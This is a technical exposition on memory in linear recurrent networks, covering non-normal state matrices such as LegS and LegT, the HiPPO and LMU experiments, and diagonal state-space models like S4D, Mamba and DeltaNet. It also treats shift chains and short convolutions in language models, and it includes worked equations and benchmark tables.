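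Similarly, the squared length of LegT's state falls at a rate of ((p'x)² + (q'x)²)/θ, where q has the entries of p with alternating signs and q'x is the estimate of the value leaving the window. The length can stay constant for a moment, but it cannot increase.

Both results depend on measuring the state in coefficients of the scaled polynomials. The LMU scales the polynomials differently, so the length of a three-coefficient LegT state can grow at first, although the system is otherwise the same. Discretizing with the bilinear method preserves the absence of growth for any step size, but forward Euler does not. With Δ = 1, forward Euler turns the size-2 LegS matrix into one with rows (0, 0) and (−√3, −1), which can double the length of a state in one step. Gu and colleagues used the bilinear method for LegS in their *HiPPO* experiments.

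### Memory through transport

A single pulse shows how LegS keeps track of time without amplification. At size 2, a pulse of size 1 sets the state to (1, √3), after which the time-invariant layer evolves as follows:

| Age of the pulse | First coefficient | Second coefficient | Length of the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.73 | 2 |
| 0.69 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.37 | −0.17 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.14 | −0.17 | 0.22 |
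| 3 | 0.05 | −0.08 | 0.09 |

After age 0.69, the second coefficient grows in magnitude for a while because the first one drives it, even though the state as a whole keeps shrinking. The ratio of the second coefficient to the first falls steadily from 1.73 towards −1.73, so it determines the pulse's age. The first coefficient alone is a leaky integrator, and it can have the same value for a large old pulse as for a small recent one. Several pulses add together in each coefficient, so distinguishing them takes more coefficients.

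A chain with weights above one protects a signal from noise by enlarging it, whereas LegS only moves a shrinking signal between coefficients. The noise theory of Ganguli and colleagues, applied in continuous time, makes the difference exact. Suppose every coefficient receives independent noise of equal strength. The covariance C of the accumulated noise then satisfies

A C + C A' = −I

Let R be the integral of xx' over the response to a pulse. It satisfies

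A R + R A' = −pp'

Adding the equations shows that C + R solves AX + XA' = −I − pp'. By the formula for the symmetric part, the identity matrix also solves this equation. Because A is stable, the solution is unique, so R = I − C. The total Fisher memory is the trace of C^(−1)R, which equals the trace of C^(−1) minus N. Multiplying the first equation by C^(−1) and taking traces shows that the trace of C^(−1) is N(N+1), so the total is N².

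The input weights p also have squared length N², so the total Fisher memory of LegS, relative to the strength of the input, is exactly 1 at every size. This is the same as for any normal matrix, so the strong non-normality of LegS gives it no advantage in total memory under this kind of noise. For LegT at size 2, the relative total is 1.21.

LegS is also closer to a normal matrix than its Henrici index suggests, because a single rank-one term accounts for all of its non-normality. Adding ½pp' to LegS gives −½I plus an antisymmetric matrix, and this sum is normal, with eigenvalues whose real part is −½. S4 uses this decomposition to avoid the unusable eigenvectors of LegS, and later models drop the rank-one term.

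### The original LMU experiments

The 2019 LMU combines a linear memory governed by LegT with an ordinary nonlinear hidden state. At each step, the network writes one learned combination of its input, hidden state and memory into the memory, and the hidden state reads the memory's coefficients. Voelker and colleagues kept the LegT matrix fixed and trained the weights around it.

Voelker and colleagues also showed that the LMU could, without any training, recall its input at five delays spread over a window of up to 100,000 steps. It did this almost perfectly with 100 memory variables and five outputs, while an LSTM with 100 units struggled once the window reached 400 steps. But they lengthened the window by sampling the same signal more finely. The signal had no frequencies above 10 Hz and the window always lasted one second, so the window contained only about 20 independent values, however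 many steps it had. They note that for white noise, the number of coefficients has to grow in proportion to the number of steps.

On the permuted digits, the LMU reached 97.15% accuracy, compared with a previous best of 96.1% for recurrent networks. It had 256 memory variables and 212 hidden units, fewer in total than the 784 pixels in each image. Like the wave RNN, it beat a linear classifier given all the pixels, which reached 92.65%.

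Voelker and colleagues also tested how much the exact matrix matters. They added a constant between −0.01 and 0.01 to the diagonal of the discretized matrix and retrained the network. Accuracy fell in every case, and larger changes reduced it to chance. This is evidence that the eigenvalues matter, but not that non-normality does, because the added constant shifts every eigenvalue by the same amount and leaves the one-way links in the Schur form unchanged.

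In a third experiment, the LMU predicted a chaotic time series 15 steps ahead with a normalised error of 0.054, compared with 0.079 for an LSTM with a similar number of parameters. Each LMU layer stored a window of four steps in four variables, so no compression was necessary and a four-unit chain could have held the same inputs.

### The original HiPPO experiments

In 2020, Gu and colleagues added different fixed memories to the same small gated network and compared their accuracy on the permuted digits. Every network had 512 hidden units, and each accuracy is an average over three runs on validation data.

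| Memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| LegS | 98.34% |
| LegT, window of 200 steps | 98.00% |
| LegT, window of 2,000 steps | 97.90% |
| LegT, window of 20 steps | 91.75% |
| Random matrices | 69.93% |
| No added memory | 89.37% |

The network did worse with the random matrices than with no added memory, so the 28-point gap between them and LegS exaggerates how much LegS helps. LegS gained 9 points over the network without added memory. LegT did nearly as well as LegS when its window was long enough, so the strictly one-way structure of LegS was not essential. A third HiPPO matrix, LagT, which weights the past exponentially and is triangular like LegS, reached 98.15%.

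The window length mattered more on the copy task with a delay of 200 steps. LegS learned fastest. LegT also learned quickly with a window of 200 steps, but much more slowly with 20 or 2,000. On movie reviews, where long memory seems to matter less, LegS reached 87.8% and an LSTM 87.3%.

The factor 1/t gave LegS its clearest advantage, robustness to changes in sampling rate. Gu and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten characters from pen movements, then tested them on recordings with a different sampling rate. LegS classified 88.8% correctly when the rate doubled and 90.1% when it halved, compared with 31.9% and 28.2% for an LSTM and 6.0% and 13.1% for the LMU. All the networks exceeded 95% when the rate did not change. A time-invariant LegS layer would not have this robustness unless Δ were adjusted to the new rate.

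Gu and colleagues also reconstructed a signal of a million steps from 256 coefficients. As with the LMU's long windows, the number of steps is a poor measure of the amount of information. The signal lasted 100 seconds and had no frequencies above 1 Hz, so it contained about 200 independent values, fewer than the 256 coefficients.

In state-space models, LegS then became a starting point for training instead of a fixed memory. In their S4 paper, Gu and colleagues report that an earlier model's accuracy on unpermuted digits rose from 60% to 98% when LegS replaced a random initial matrix. A good starting matrix therefore helps, but the gain can't be attributed to LegS's one-way links alone, because its eigenvalues also differ from those of a random matrix.

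### Current versions with explicit memory

Fixed Legendre memories remain in use. *Algorithm-hardware co-design of neuromorphic networks with dual memory pathways* (2025) uses one as the slow memory of a network for brain-inspired chips. *Parallel Delayed Memory Units for Enhanced Temporal Modeling* (2025) applies the approach to biomedical signals and animal sounds, and *Legendre Memory Unit with A Multi-Slice Compensation Model* (2026) applies it to wind-speed forecasts. Because the matrix is fixed and linear, fixed filters applied to the recent inputs can replace the recurrence, as *Discrete Function Bases and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) shows. The network then has to keep the raw inputs in an ordinary delay line.

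State-space models such as Mamba let the input control how the state changes, which makes it hard to tell what they store. Goffinet, Hanks and Carlson (2026), in *HiPPO Zoo*, added similar abilities to LegT and LegS while keeping the coefficients' meaning clear.

Salience HiPPO multiplies both A and B by a learned positive number g(t). This generalises the factor 1/t, since any such multiplier only changes how fast time passes in the memory. When g(t) is close to zero for unimportant inputs, time in the memory almost stops, so those inputs take up hardly any of the window. Associative Memory HiPPO adds a second set of polynomials, which describe functions of an address between 0 and 1 instead of time. The network can write a value at one address and read it back later.

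Goffinet and colleagues tested both on selective copying, where the network has to reproduce certain symbols and ignore the rest, and on associative recall, where it has to return the symbol paired with a cue. All networks in the table have one layer and about 25,000 parameters. S4D is a version of S4 with a diagonal state matrix.

| Network | Selective copying | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
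| Plain HiPPO | 27.6% | 22.8% |
| Salience HiPPO | 100.0% | 27.1% |
| Associative Memory HiPPO | 65.7% | 100.0% |
| S4D | 81.0% | 33.2% |
| LSTM | 60.8% | 32.7% |
| Transformer | 22.1% | 33.9% |

Each new mechanism solved only the task it was designed for. The Legendre summary alone solved neither, because it stores unimportant inputs as accurately as important ones and cannot look up an item by its content.

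The other three variants address different limitations of the basic design. Multiscale HiPPO stores summaries for a continuous range of window lengths in a single linear system, and it matched or beat separate single-window memories over more than three orders of magnitude. Volterra HiPPO lets the readout use products of coefficients, so it can represent interactions between inputs at different times. Forecasting HiPPO shows which parts of the past a linear forecast uses. Near-term forecasts relied on fine detail in the most recent inputs, and longer-term forecasts on smoother features that extended further back.

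These variants do less well on ordinary text. In character-level prediction on WikiText-2, plain HiPPO with a nonlinear readout had a perplexity of 6.80, compared with 5.54 for Mamba (lower is better). Salience HiPPO had a perplexity of 7.52, and Associative Memory HiPPO had 20.41.

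## Replacement tests: do state-space models need the non-normal part?

S4 starts from LegS, a strongly non-normal matrix, but most later state-space models have no one-way links in their state matrices. A short argument suggests that they lose nothing. Write a linear layer as

h_t = W h_(t−1) + B u_t, y_t = C h_t

An input from k steps ago contributes C W^k B u_(t−k) to the output. If we write the state in other coordinates, h = S z, where S is any invertible matrix, the state matrix becomes S^(−1) W S, the input weights become S^(−1) B, and the output weights become C S. The factors of S cancel, so each input produces the same output as before. If the columns of S are eigenvectors of W, the new state matrix is diagonal and therefore normal. Gu and colleagues used this change of basis to motivate S4.

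LegS at size 2 shows where the one-way link goes. After a pulse, its state in eigenvector coordinates consists of two numbers that decay independently, e^(−t) and 2√3 e^(−2t). The second Legendre coefficient is a weighted sum of them:

−√3 e^(−t) + 2√3 e^(−2t)

This is the same sign-changing response as in LegS. The link is no longer in the state matrix, and its effect is now in the input and output weights.

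### Limits of the argument

The argument applies only to linear recurrences. In a nonlinear network, the activation function f acts on each unit separately, so applying it before a change of basis gives a different result from applying it after. The argument therefore doesn't apply to the experiments of Orhan and Pitkow or of Kerg and colleagues, which used nonlinear networks.

Changing a noisy network's coordinates also transforms its noise, and the information in the state stays the same. But if someone builds a diagonal network, each unit has new, independent noise. By the theorem of Ganguli and colleagues, the diagonal network's total Fisher memory relative to its input strength is then 1, whatever the original network's total was.

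Gradient descent also depends on the coordinates. A small step in the entries of W changes the layer differently from a small step in the eigenvalues and the rewritten weights, so two layers with identical outputs can learn differently.

The change of basis can also magnify rounding errors by a factor of up to S's condition number. *Diagonal State Spaces are as Effective as Structured State Spaces* (Gupta, Gu and Berant, 2022) proves that a diagonal equivalent exists under mild conditions, but notes that the diagonal version's parameters can be much larger than the original ones, as happens for LegS.

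Finally, S does not exist for matrices with too few eigenvectors, such as the open chain.

### A chain with a very weak closing link

The only eigenvector of an open chain is the state in which just the last unit is active. Apart from the order of its units, the matrix is a single Jordan block, so no change of basis makes it diagonal. A diagonal system also cannot match the chain's output indefinitely, because its response to a pulse is a sum of terms c_i λ_i^k, which cannot be nonzero at step 99 and zero at every later step.

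A tiny change makes the matrix diagonalizable by separating its eigenvalues. In the earlier example, adding a closing weight of 10^−10 to a 100-unit chain with weights of 1 moved the eigenvalues from zero to 100 evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79. The eigenvector for λ has the entries 1, λ^(−1), …, λ^(−99), so its last entry is about 8 billion times larger in magnitude than its first. The matrix S of these eigenvectors is a Fourier matrix with its rows scaled by the magnitudes of these entries, so its condition number is also about 8 × 10^9.

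In these coordinates, an input starts as 100 equally large components, which rotate and shrink by a factor of 0.79 per step. By the time the input would have reached the last unit of the chain, the readout has to multiply the components by 8 billion to recover it. This also multiplies the rounding errors from newer inputs, which arrived at full size. In single precision, which has about seven digits, these errors make roughly the 20 oldest inputs unrecoverable. In double precision, which has about 16 digits, the readout can still recover all 100. The original chain stores all of them exactly in either format.

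This sensitivity is described by the matrix's ε-pseudospectrum, the set of all numbers that become eigenvalues after some perturbation of size at most ε. For a normal matrix, it consists of discs of radius ε around the eigenvalues. In the 100-unit chain, a closing weight of z^100 makes z an eigenvalue, so the 10^−10-pseudospectrum contains every complex number of modulus up to 0.79. Even a perturbation of 10^−16, about the size of a rounding error in double precision, can produce eigenvalues of modulus 0.69. So although the exact chain's eigenvalues suggest immediate forgetting, the chain is extremely close to matrices whose modes fade over many steps.

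A stronger closing link makes the diagonal version easier to compute but less like an open chain. With a weight of 0.01, the condition number is only about 95, but a hundredth of every old input returns to the first unit. With a weight of 1, the chain becomes a ring, which has a condition number of 1 and still matches the open chain on sequences of up to 100 steps.

Extra units ease the trade-off. In a ring of 1,000 units with equal links of weight 0.977, an input returns to its starting point at about 10^−10 of its original size. Reading it after 99 steps requires enlarging it only tenfold. The ring's matrix is normal, so a normal matrix can imitate a chain very closely if it has enough units.

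*Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (Rochau, 2026) generalizes the result, showing that complex diagonal models can approximate the output of any constant state matrix on a fixed finite input without extra units. It does not limit the size of the weights required, and their size is the problem when approximating the nearly closed chain.

### Starting S4 from other matrices

The first replacement tests changed the initial state matrix. In their S4 paper, Gu and colleagues trained small models on sequential CIFAR-10, in which a network reads a photograph pixel by pixel and then classifies it. They compared LegS with a random Gaussian matrix and a random diagonal matrix. When the state matrix was trainable, all three models classified the training images perfectly, but their validation accuracies differed by more than 15 percentage points. LegS did best, and with light regularization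 it reached 84.27% on the test set.

A random matrix of S4's normal-plus-low-rank form also did poorly, so LegS is a good starting point for reasons other than its form. But as in the earlier test on digits, the eigenvalues differ too, and a dense random matrix is also non-normal, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the one-way links.

Gupta and colleagues ran a more specific test with DSS, a diagonal model. DSS drops the rank-one term that makes LegS non-normal and starts from the eigenvalues of the remaining normal part. At size 2, these are −0.5 ± 0.87i, while those of LegS are −1 and −2, so DSS starts as a different system rather than as LegS in another basis.

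"Diagonal State Spaces are as Effective as Structured State Spaces" compared DSS with S4 on the Long Range Arena, a set of six classification tasks with sequences of about 1,000 to 16,000 steps. DSS averaged 81.88% accuracy, compared with 80.21% for the paper's own run of S4. Nearly all of the lead came from a text task on which DSS had a higher learning rate for the step size. On the other five tasks, DSS averaged 81.3% and S4 averaged 81.2%. The two models also performed about equally well on raw speech.

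Gupta and colleagues then made two variants of DSS. One started from random eigenvalues, and the other could use only the last 128 inputs in each layer. In the Path-X task, the model has to decide whether a path connects two marks in an image of 16,384 pixels. Pathfinder is the same task with smaller images.

| Version of DSS | Images | Pathfinder | Path-X | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.7% | 84.6% | 87.8% | 97.7% |
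| Random eigenvalues | 72.1% | 77.5% | failed | 96.8% |
| Last 128 inputs only | 83.8% | 65.1% | failed | 96.7% |

The choice of eigenvalues matters even without one-way links. The random version was a harsh test, though, because about half of its eigenvalues had positive real parts, which produced growing modes that DSS had to rescale.

S4D also keeps only the normal part of LegS. *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (Smith, Warrington and Linderman, 2022) introduced S5, which starts from the same part but processes all input channels in one larger system. S5 needs a diagonal matrix for speed because it computes many time steps in parallel by multiplying state matrices. The number of operations in each product grows with the cube of the state size for full matrices but only linearly for diagonal ones.

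The LRU uses a complex diagonal state matrix that is not derived from HiPPO. In Zucchet and Orvieto's experiments, it learned to imitate other linear networks better than a full recurrent matrix did. This is evidence that a linear memory can be useful without either the one-way links of LegS or its normal part, although the experiments did not compare the LRU with S4.

In *W4S4*, Babaei, White and Baraniuk (2025) kept the idea of a carefully designed starting matrix but built it from wavelets, which are short, localised waves, instead of Legendre polynomials. This matrix can be diagonalized without large rounding errors. They report that it consistently outperformed HiPPO in S4, even when they did not train the state matrix, so the nearly parallel eigenvectors of LegS do not seem to be what makes it useful.

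### Frequencies at which S4D goes wrong

Models with similar benchmark scores can still behave differently. In *Robustifying State-space Models for Long Sequences via Approximate Diagonalization*, Yu, Nigmetov and colleagues (2023) compared how strongly S4 and S4D respond to sine waves of different frequencies at the start of training. S4's response is smooth, while S4D's has sharp spikes.

The spikes are resonances. Every eigenvalue in S4D starts with real part −½, so each complex pair behaves like a lightly damped oscillator that responds most strongly near its own frequency. The eigenvalues of LegS are real and produce no such oscillations. For any fixed, sufficiently smooth input, the difference between the two outputs shrinks in proportion to 1/N as the state size N grows. But the last spike never flattens out and moves to higher frequencies, roughly in proportion to N², so for every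 N some input makes the two outputs differ substantially.

In one experiment, the models had to identify the frequency and amplitude of a sine wave. They were trained on frequencies from 0 to 80 and tested on frequencies up to 100. S4D had a spike near 83. Above 80, as the true amplitude rose from 0 to 1, S4D's estimate fell to below −4. S4 extrapolated much better. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues added sine waves near the spikes to the CIFAR-10 test images, which lowered S4D's accuracy. They chose this noise to make S4D fail, so the experiment does not measure its performance under ordinary noise.

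Their remedy, perturb-then-diagonalize (PTD), adds a small matrix to LegS and diagonalizes the sum. As with the chain, a small perturbation can make the eigenvectors much easier to compute with. The new eigenvalues may be far from those of LegS, but the response to every frequency stays close to the original. The error in this response grows in proportion to the size of the perturbation and only logarithmically with the state size. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was best when the perturbation was between 1% and 100% of the size of LegS. Smaller perturbations left the eigenvectors badly conditioned, and larger ones made the starting matrix essentially random.

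Yu and colleagues give these accuracies on the Long Range Arena, which include an improved result for S4:

| Model | Starting matrix | Average | Path-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | LegS | 86.09% | 96.35% |
| S4D | Normal part of LegS | 84.89% | 91.95% |
| S4-PTD | Perturbed LegS, diagonalized | 86.58% | 96.39% |
| S5 | Normal part of LegS | 87.46% | 98.58% |
| S5-PTD | Perturbed LegS, diagonalized | 87.61% | 98.52% |

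S4D scores more than four points below S4 on Path-X. S4-PTD recovers the loss with a state matrix that is also diagonal, using different eigenvalues and input weights to restore the response of LegS. The recovery is therefore not evidence for non-normal state matrices. S5 beats S4 using the same normal part as S4D, so the other design choices in these models matter at least as much as the rank-one term.

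### Real and complex diagonals

All the successful diagonal replacements above have complex eigenvalues. *Provable Benefits of Complex Parameterizations for Structured State Space Models* (Ran-Milo, Lumbroso and colleagues, 2024) explains why real eigenvalues are much worse at producing a delay.

A diagonal model with eigenvalues between 0 and 1 needs very large weights to output a unit pulse after exactly 15 steps. Its response is a weighted sum of decays λ^k. If we take differences between successive values of a decay ten times in total, the result at step 10 is λ^10 (1 − λ)^10 in absolute value, which is at most 2^(−20), or about one millionth. The same calculation gives 252 for the pulse, so the absolute values of the weights must sum to at least 252 × 2^20, or about 264 million.

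Negative eigenvalues do not solve the problem, because their powers still vary smoothly at every second step. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that the number of units times the largest weight must grow exponentially with the delay. For an accurate delay of 100 steps, this product must be at least about 4 × 10^27. Gradient descent would need exponentially many steps to reach such weights under their assumptions, and ordinary floating-point numbers could not represent the weights precisely enough.

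A complex diagonal model avoids this by using the eigenvalues of a ring, which are evenly spaced around a circle. With as many units as time steps, it can reproduce any bounded linear response over the sequence with moderate weights. In experiments, real-valued models with 1,024 units could not learn a delay within a sequence of 32 steps. Their best error was 0.767, compared with an error of 1 for always outputting zero. Complex models learned close approximations on sequences of up to 256 steps.

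A state matrix with only real eigenvalues must be non-normal to produce long delays with a reasonable number of units and reasonable weights. A normal matrix with real eigenvalues can be made diagonal by a change of basis that preserves the lengths of the input and output weights, so the bound applies to it as well. The open chain also has only real eigenvalues, but its one-way links make it non-normal, and it produces a 100-step delay with weights of 1. If complex eigenvalues are allowed, rotation can produce long delays instead.

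### What benchmark scores can establish

When a diagonal model matches S4 on a benchmark, it shows that the score can be reached without a non-normal state matrix, but not that the task requires long memory. On images, for example, DSS lost only about two points when each layer could use just the last 128 of 1,024 inputs. Path-X is more informative because the restricted model failed on it. S4D's spikes also show that two models can score similarly yet respond very differently to inputs that are rare in the benchmark.

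These tests also remove non-normality only within a layer. Suppose one layer has a single unit with self-weight a and feeds a second unit with self-weight b through a link of weight c. Without the nonlinearity between the layers, their joint state matrix is

```
a    0
ca   b
```

This matrix is non-normal whenever ca is nonzero, even though each layer is normal. If a and b are also equal, the matrix cannot be diagonalized. A deep network of diagonal layers therefore passes information one way from layer to layer. It could use this structure for transient memory, and equal benchmark scores cannot show whether it does.

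### What survives in current models

By default, Mamba initializes its diagonal matrix with LegS's eigenvalues (−1, −2, −3 and so on) but leaves out the couplings, so each state value decays at its own rate. The input controls the size of the time step, so it can speed up or slow down all these decays.

Mamba's real diagonal recurrent matrix is poor at producing delays, but a short convolution before the recurrence gives the network direct access to the last few inputs. What the network writes into the state also depends on the input. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that this input-dependent selection let real models match or beat complex ones on some tasks, but not on others.

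Mamba-2 simplifies the state matrix further, to a single number times the identity in each of its parallel heads. *Mamba-3* (2026) reintroduces complex state transitions to make the model more expressive. In real coordinates, these transitions rotate pairs of state values while shrinking them.

Because the matrices in these models change with the input, diagonalizing each of them separately is not enough. If every matrix has its own eigenvectors, the coordinates have to change at every step. Rochau shows that a single fixed basis works for all inputs exactly when every matrix is diagonalizable and all of them commute, meaning that the order of multiplication does not matter. S4 meets the condition if its learned matrix is diagonalizable, and S4D, DSS, S5 and the LRU always do. Rochau classifies some of the other models as follows:

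| Model | State matrix at each step | Equivalent to a diagonal model? |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | Real diagonal | Yes |
| Mamba-2 | A number times the identity | Yes |
| Mamba-3 | Rotations of fixed pairs, with decay | Yes, with complex numbers |
| DeltaNet | Identity minus a rank-one matrix | No |
| RWKV-7 | Diagonal minus a rank-one matrix | No |
| H3's shift layer | Open chain | No |

H3's shift layer is excluded because a chain lacks eigenvectors. DeltaNet and RWKV-7 are excluded because their matrices generally do not commute.

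DeltaNet erases part of its state along a direction that the input selects, before writing new information there. With a direction k of length 1, its state matrix is I − βkk', which is symmetric and therefore normal. But a product of such matrices can be non-normal. Suppose β = 1, and the network first erases along (1, 0) and then along (1, 1)/√2. The combined effect is

```
0   −0.5
0    0.5
```

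which has the eigenvalues 0 and 0.5 and a Henrici index of 0.5. Neither step can lengthen the state, so the product cannot amplify it. But memory over several steps depends on the product, so a model can have non-normal dynamics even though its matrix is normal at every step.

A model outside Rochau's class is not necessarily able to compute more than the models in it. If the coordinates may depend on the entire past input, any sequence of invertible matrices can be rewritten as identity matrices by moving their effect into how the state is written and read. This preserves the output but may lose the simple, local rules that make these models practical.

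State-tracking tasks test more directly what models lose under the restriction. In *FLASH PD-SSM*, Carzaniga, Menet and colleagues (2026) compared models on four tasks in which each input changes the state of a small machine, such as one that tracks whether a count is odd or even. They trained the models on sequences of up to 40 steps and tested them on sequences of 40 to 256. Mamba-2 averaged 58.9% accuracy, DeltaNet 62.5% and Mamba-3 73.0%, compared with 35% for guessing. PD-SSM, an earlier model whose matrices have one nonzero entry per column, reached 98.8%.

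DeltaNet did worse than Mamba-3, so non-commuting matrices do not guarantee success. A version of DeltaNet whose eigenvalues can be negative reached 77.7%, so the range of eigenvalues matters too. PD-SSM's matrices can represent a ring and, with one entry set to zero, an open chain. But they can also map several states to the same state and switch between such mappings from one input to the next. PD-SSM's success is therefore evidence that flexible, input-dependent transitions help, but it does not show whether a fixed non-normal matrix would help on its own.

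## Shift matrices and short convolutions in language models

Rochau's list of models contains one open chain, the shift layer of H3. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) deliberately built a chain into a language model while most designers of state-space models were simplifying the state matrix to a diagonal one. Fu, Dao and colleagues had found that earlier state-space models were poor at recalling the token (a word or piece of a word) that followed a particular earlier token, and at comparing tokens at different positions.

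### H3's shift layer

An H3 layer computes keys k, values v and queries q from its input. The keys enter a state-space model whose state matrix is an open chain of m units with weights of 1. If they enter at the first unit, the state holds the latest m keys, from k_t back to k_(t−m+1). The layer multiplies the chain's output by the current value and passes the product to a second state-space model, which has a diagonal state matrix and can hold the product for much longer. It then multiplies that model's output by the current query.

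In the simplest case, the readout picks out the chain's second unit, and the diagonal part is an integrator:

s_t = s_(t−1) + k_(t−1) v_t

y_t = q_t s_t

This is enough for associative recall, the task of returning the value paired with a repeated key. For example, in the sequence a, 2, c, 4, a, the answer is 2. One part of the layer, called a head, handles the key a. Its k and q are 1 when the current token is a and 0 otherwise. Its v is the token's number, or 0 if the token is a letter.

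| Token | Previous key, k_(t−1) | Value, v_t | Stored, s_t | Query, q_t | Output, y_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The head stores the 2 because the token before it was a. It does not store the 4, which would need a second head for the key c. Without the one-step delay, the product would be k_t v_t, which is always zero here because no token is both a key and a value. The chain therefore only has to carry information across one step, and the integrator retains the result over the remaining steps. If the pair a, 2 occurred twice, the integrator would hold 4, so Fu and colleagues encode values as patterns of zeros and ones, because repetition only scales such a pattern.

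They compared two-layer models on this task and on a simpler one, in which the model has to recall the token that followed a special marker:

| Model | Token after the marker | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| Guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |

Attention, the mechanism used in Transformers, gives each token direct access to all earlier ones. On web text, H3 had a perplexity (lower is better) of 21.0, compared with 20.6 for a Transformer, 24.0 for Gated State Spaces and 24.9 for S4D.

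These results show that the whole design works, but not how much the chain contributes. Fu and colleagues report no version of H3 without the shift, and S4D lacks both the shift and the multiplications. Their language models also used a state size of 64, although the recall mechanism needs only two units in the chain.

Adding two attention layers to each model cut H3's lead over Gated State Spaces from 3.0 points to 0.2. One possible reason is that attention can perform the shift itself. Fu and colleagues sketch a two-layer attention network for associative recall whose first layer fetches the previous token.

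### Companion matrices: a shift plus one learned column

H3's shift matrix is fixed, so training cannot turn the chain into slow modes or a ring. Zhang, Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Effectively Modeling Time Series with Simple Discrete State Spaces*, allowed such changes in SpaceTime, a model for forecasting and classifying time series. Its state matrix is a companion matrix, which is a chain with one learned column:

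```
0 0 0 a0        0 0 0 0        0 0 0 a0
1 0 0 a1   =    1 0 0 0   +    0 0 0 a1
0 1 0 a2        0 1 0 0        0 0 0 a2
0 0 1 a3        0 0 1 0        0 0 0 a3
```

The column feeds the last unit's value back into the chain. If the column is zero, the matrix is an open chain. If a0 is 1 and the other entries in the column are zero, the matrix is a ring. The column's four entries determine all the eigenvalues, which are the solutions of λ⁴ = a3 λ³ + a2 λ² + a1 λ + a0.

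Zhang and colleagues chose this form because it can reproduce autoregressive processes exactly. In an autoregressive process of order p, each value is a weighted sum of the previous p values:

u_t = φ_1 u_(t−1) + φ_2 u_(t−2) + … + φ_p u_(t−p)

A chain of p units holds exactly these values, so a readout with the weights φ_1 to φ_p predicts the next value without error. The learned column is zero in this solution, so the recurrent matrix only shifts values along the chain. Other readout weights produce a moving average or a difference between neighbouring values, and SpaceTime uses some of them as starting weights.

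Zhang and colleagues also prove that continuous-time state-space models cannot represent these processes exactly. One obstacle is that exact discretization gives the state matrix e^(ΔA), which is always invertible, so the response to a pulse cannot last for p steps and then stay at zero.

Forecasting further ahead changes the dynamics. Once the data run out, SpaceTime feeds its own predictions back in as inputs, which closes a loop around the chain. A sine wave, for example, satisfies u_t = 2 cos θ u_(t−1) − u_(t−2), where θ is the angle it advances per step. A two-unit chain can predict it, but with the prediction fed back, the state matrix becomes

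```
2 cos θ   −1
1          0
```

Its eigenvalues have modulus one, so the oscillation continues forever during generation, even though the same two units retain no information about an input after two steps when they read data.

Zhang and colleagues tested SpaceTime, S4 and S4D on artificial series, giving each model a single layer with a state size equal to the order of the process that generated the series. All three accurately forecast a smooth process of order 4, but SpaceTime forecast a less smooth process of order 6 better than the other two. Only SpaceTime recovered the true frequency response of both processes. The small state made the test hard for a diagonal model, which can imitate a chain more easily with extra units.

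On a standard forecasting benchmark, SpaceTime had the lowest squared error in 14 of 16 settings and beat S4 in 15. SpaceTime also differs from S4 in how it produces forecasts, so these results do not isolate the effect of the companion matrix. In classifying spoken words from raw audio, SpaceTime was less accurate than S4 (97.3% versus 98.3%). *Chimera* (2024) later reused the companion matrix for series with several variables.

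### A short convolution is a short chain

Most current language models with recurrent layers contain chains in a less obvious form, the short causal convolution. A causal convolution of width w outputs a weighted sum of the current input and the w − 1 inputs before it:

y_t = c_0 u_t + c_1 u_(t−1) + … + c_(w−1) u_(t−w+1)

To compute this one step at a time, a model has to store the previous w − 1 inputs, shift them at every step and drop the oldest. The stored inputs form an open chain of w − 1 units (three for a width of 4) with learned readout weights, plus a direct connection from the current input.

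Each channel usually has its own weights, and therefore its own chain. Training changes the weights c but leaves the chain as it is.

The convolution usually comes before a recurrence whose state decays. Suppose its output enters a single unit with self-weight a, with no nonlinearity in between. An input then affects that unit k steps later with the weight

c_0 a^k + c_1 a^(k−1) + … + c_k, for k < w

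and from then on, its effect shrinks by the factor a at every step. With a width of 4, the model can give the current input and the three before it any weights it needs, including zero or negative ones, but it cannot separately adjust the weights of older inputs. This suggests a division of labour in which the chain handles the last few tokens and slowly decaying modes handle the rest.

As with the two stacked layers described earlier, linking the chain to the recurrence makes the combined system non-normal. For a width of 2, its state consists of the previous input and the decaying unit, with the state matrix

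```
0     0
c_1   a
```

which is non-normal whenever c_1 is not zero.

Each Mamba layer has a convolution of this kind. *Refit the Probe* (2026) gives its width as 4 and describes a simple way to remove the chain by reducing the width to 1, leaving only a weight on the current input. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) describes a typical DeltaNet layer, which applies separate convolutions to its queries, keys and values before updating its state. The state can then receive products of one token's key and the next token's value, as in H3.

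Gated DeltaNet, a version of DeltaNet whose state also decays, has the same convolutions. Large hybrid models, which combine recurrent layers with attention, have brought these designs into wide use. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jamba has seven Mamba layers for every attention layer. *Mamba-3* cites Nemotron-H, Hunyuan-TurboS and Kimi Linear as other hybrids with recurrent layers such as Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet. The success of these hybrids fits the proposed division of labour but does not test it, because designers can copy a component from earlier models even if it is unnecessary.

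### Removing and adding the convolution

Removing the convolution is a more direct test. *Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers* (2026) reports that, in models with 300 million parameters trained on 15 billion tokens, perplexity rose for both Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet without short convolutions. Both models improved when the convolution weights could depend on the input. Mamba-2 with input-dependent convolutions performed about as well as Gated DeltaNet with ordinary ones, so improving the short chain helped Mamba-2 about as much as switching to a more elaborate recurrence.

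*2Mamba2Furious* (2026) adds parts of Mamba-2 to plain linear attention. Linear attention keeps a running sum of products of keys and values, so its state is an integrator without decay. The most useful single addition was decay, which makes older inputs count for less, and the second most useful was the convolution. Each part helped when added alone, which is the best support for the division of labour.

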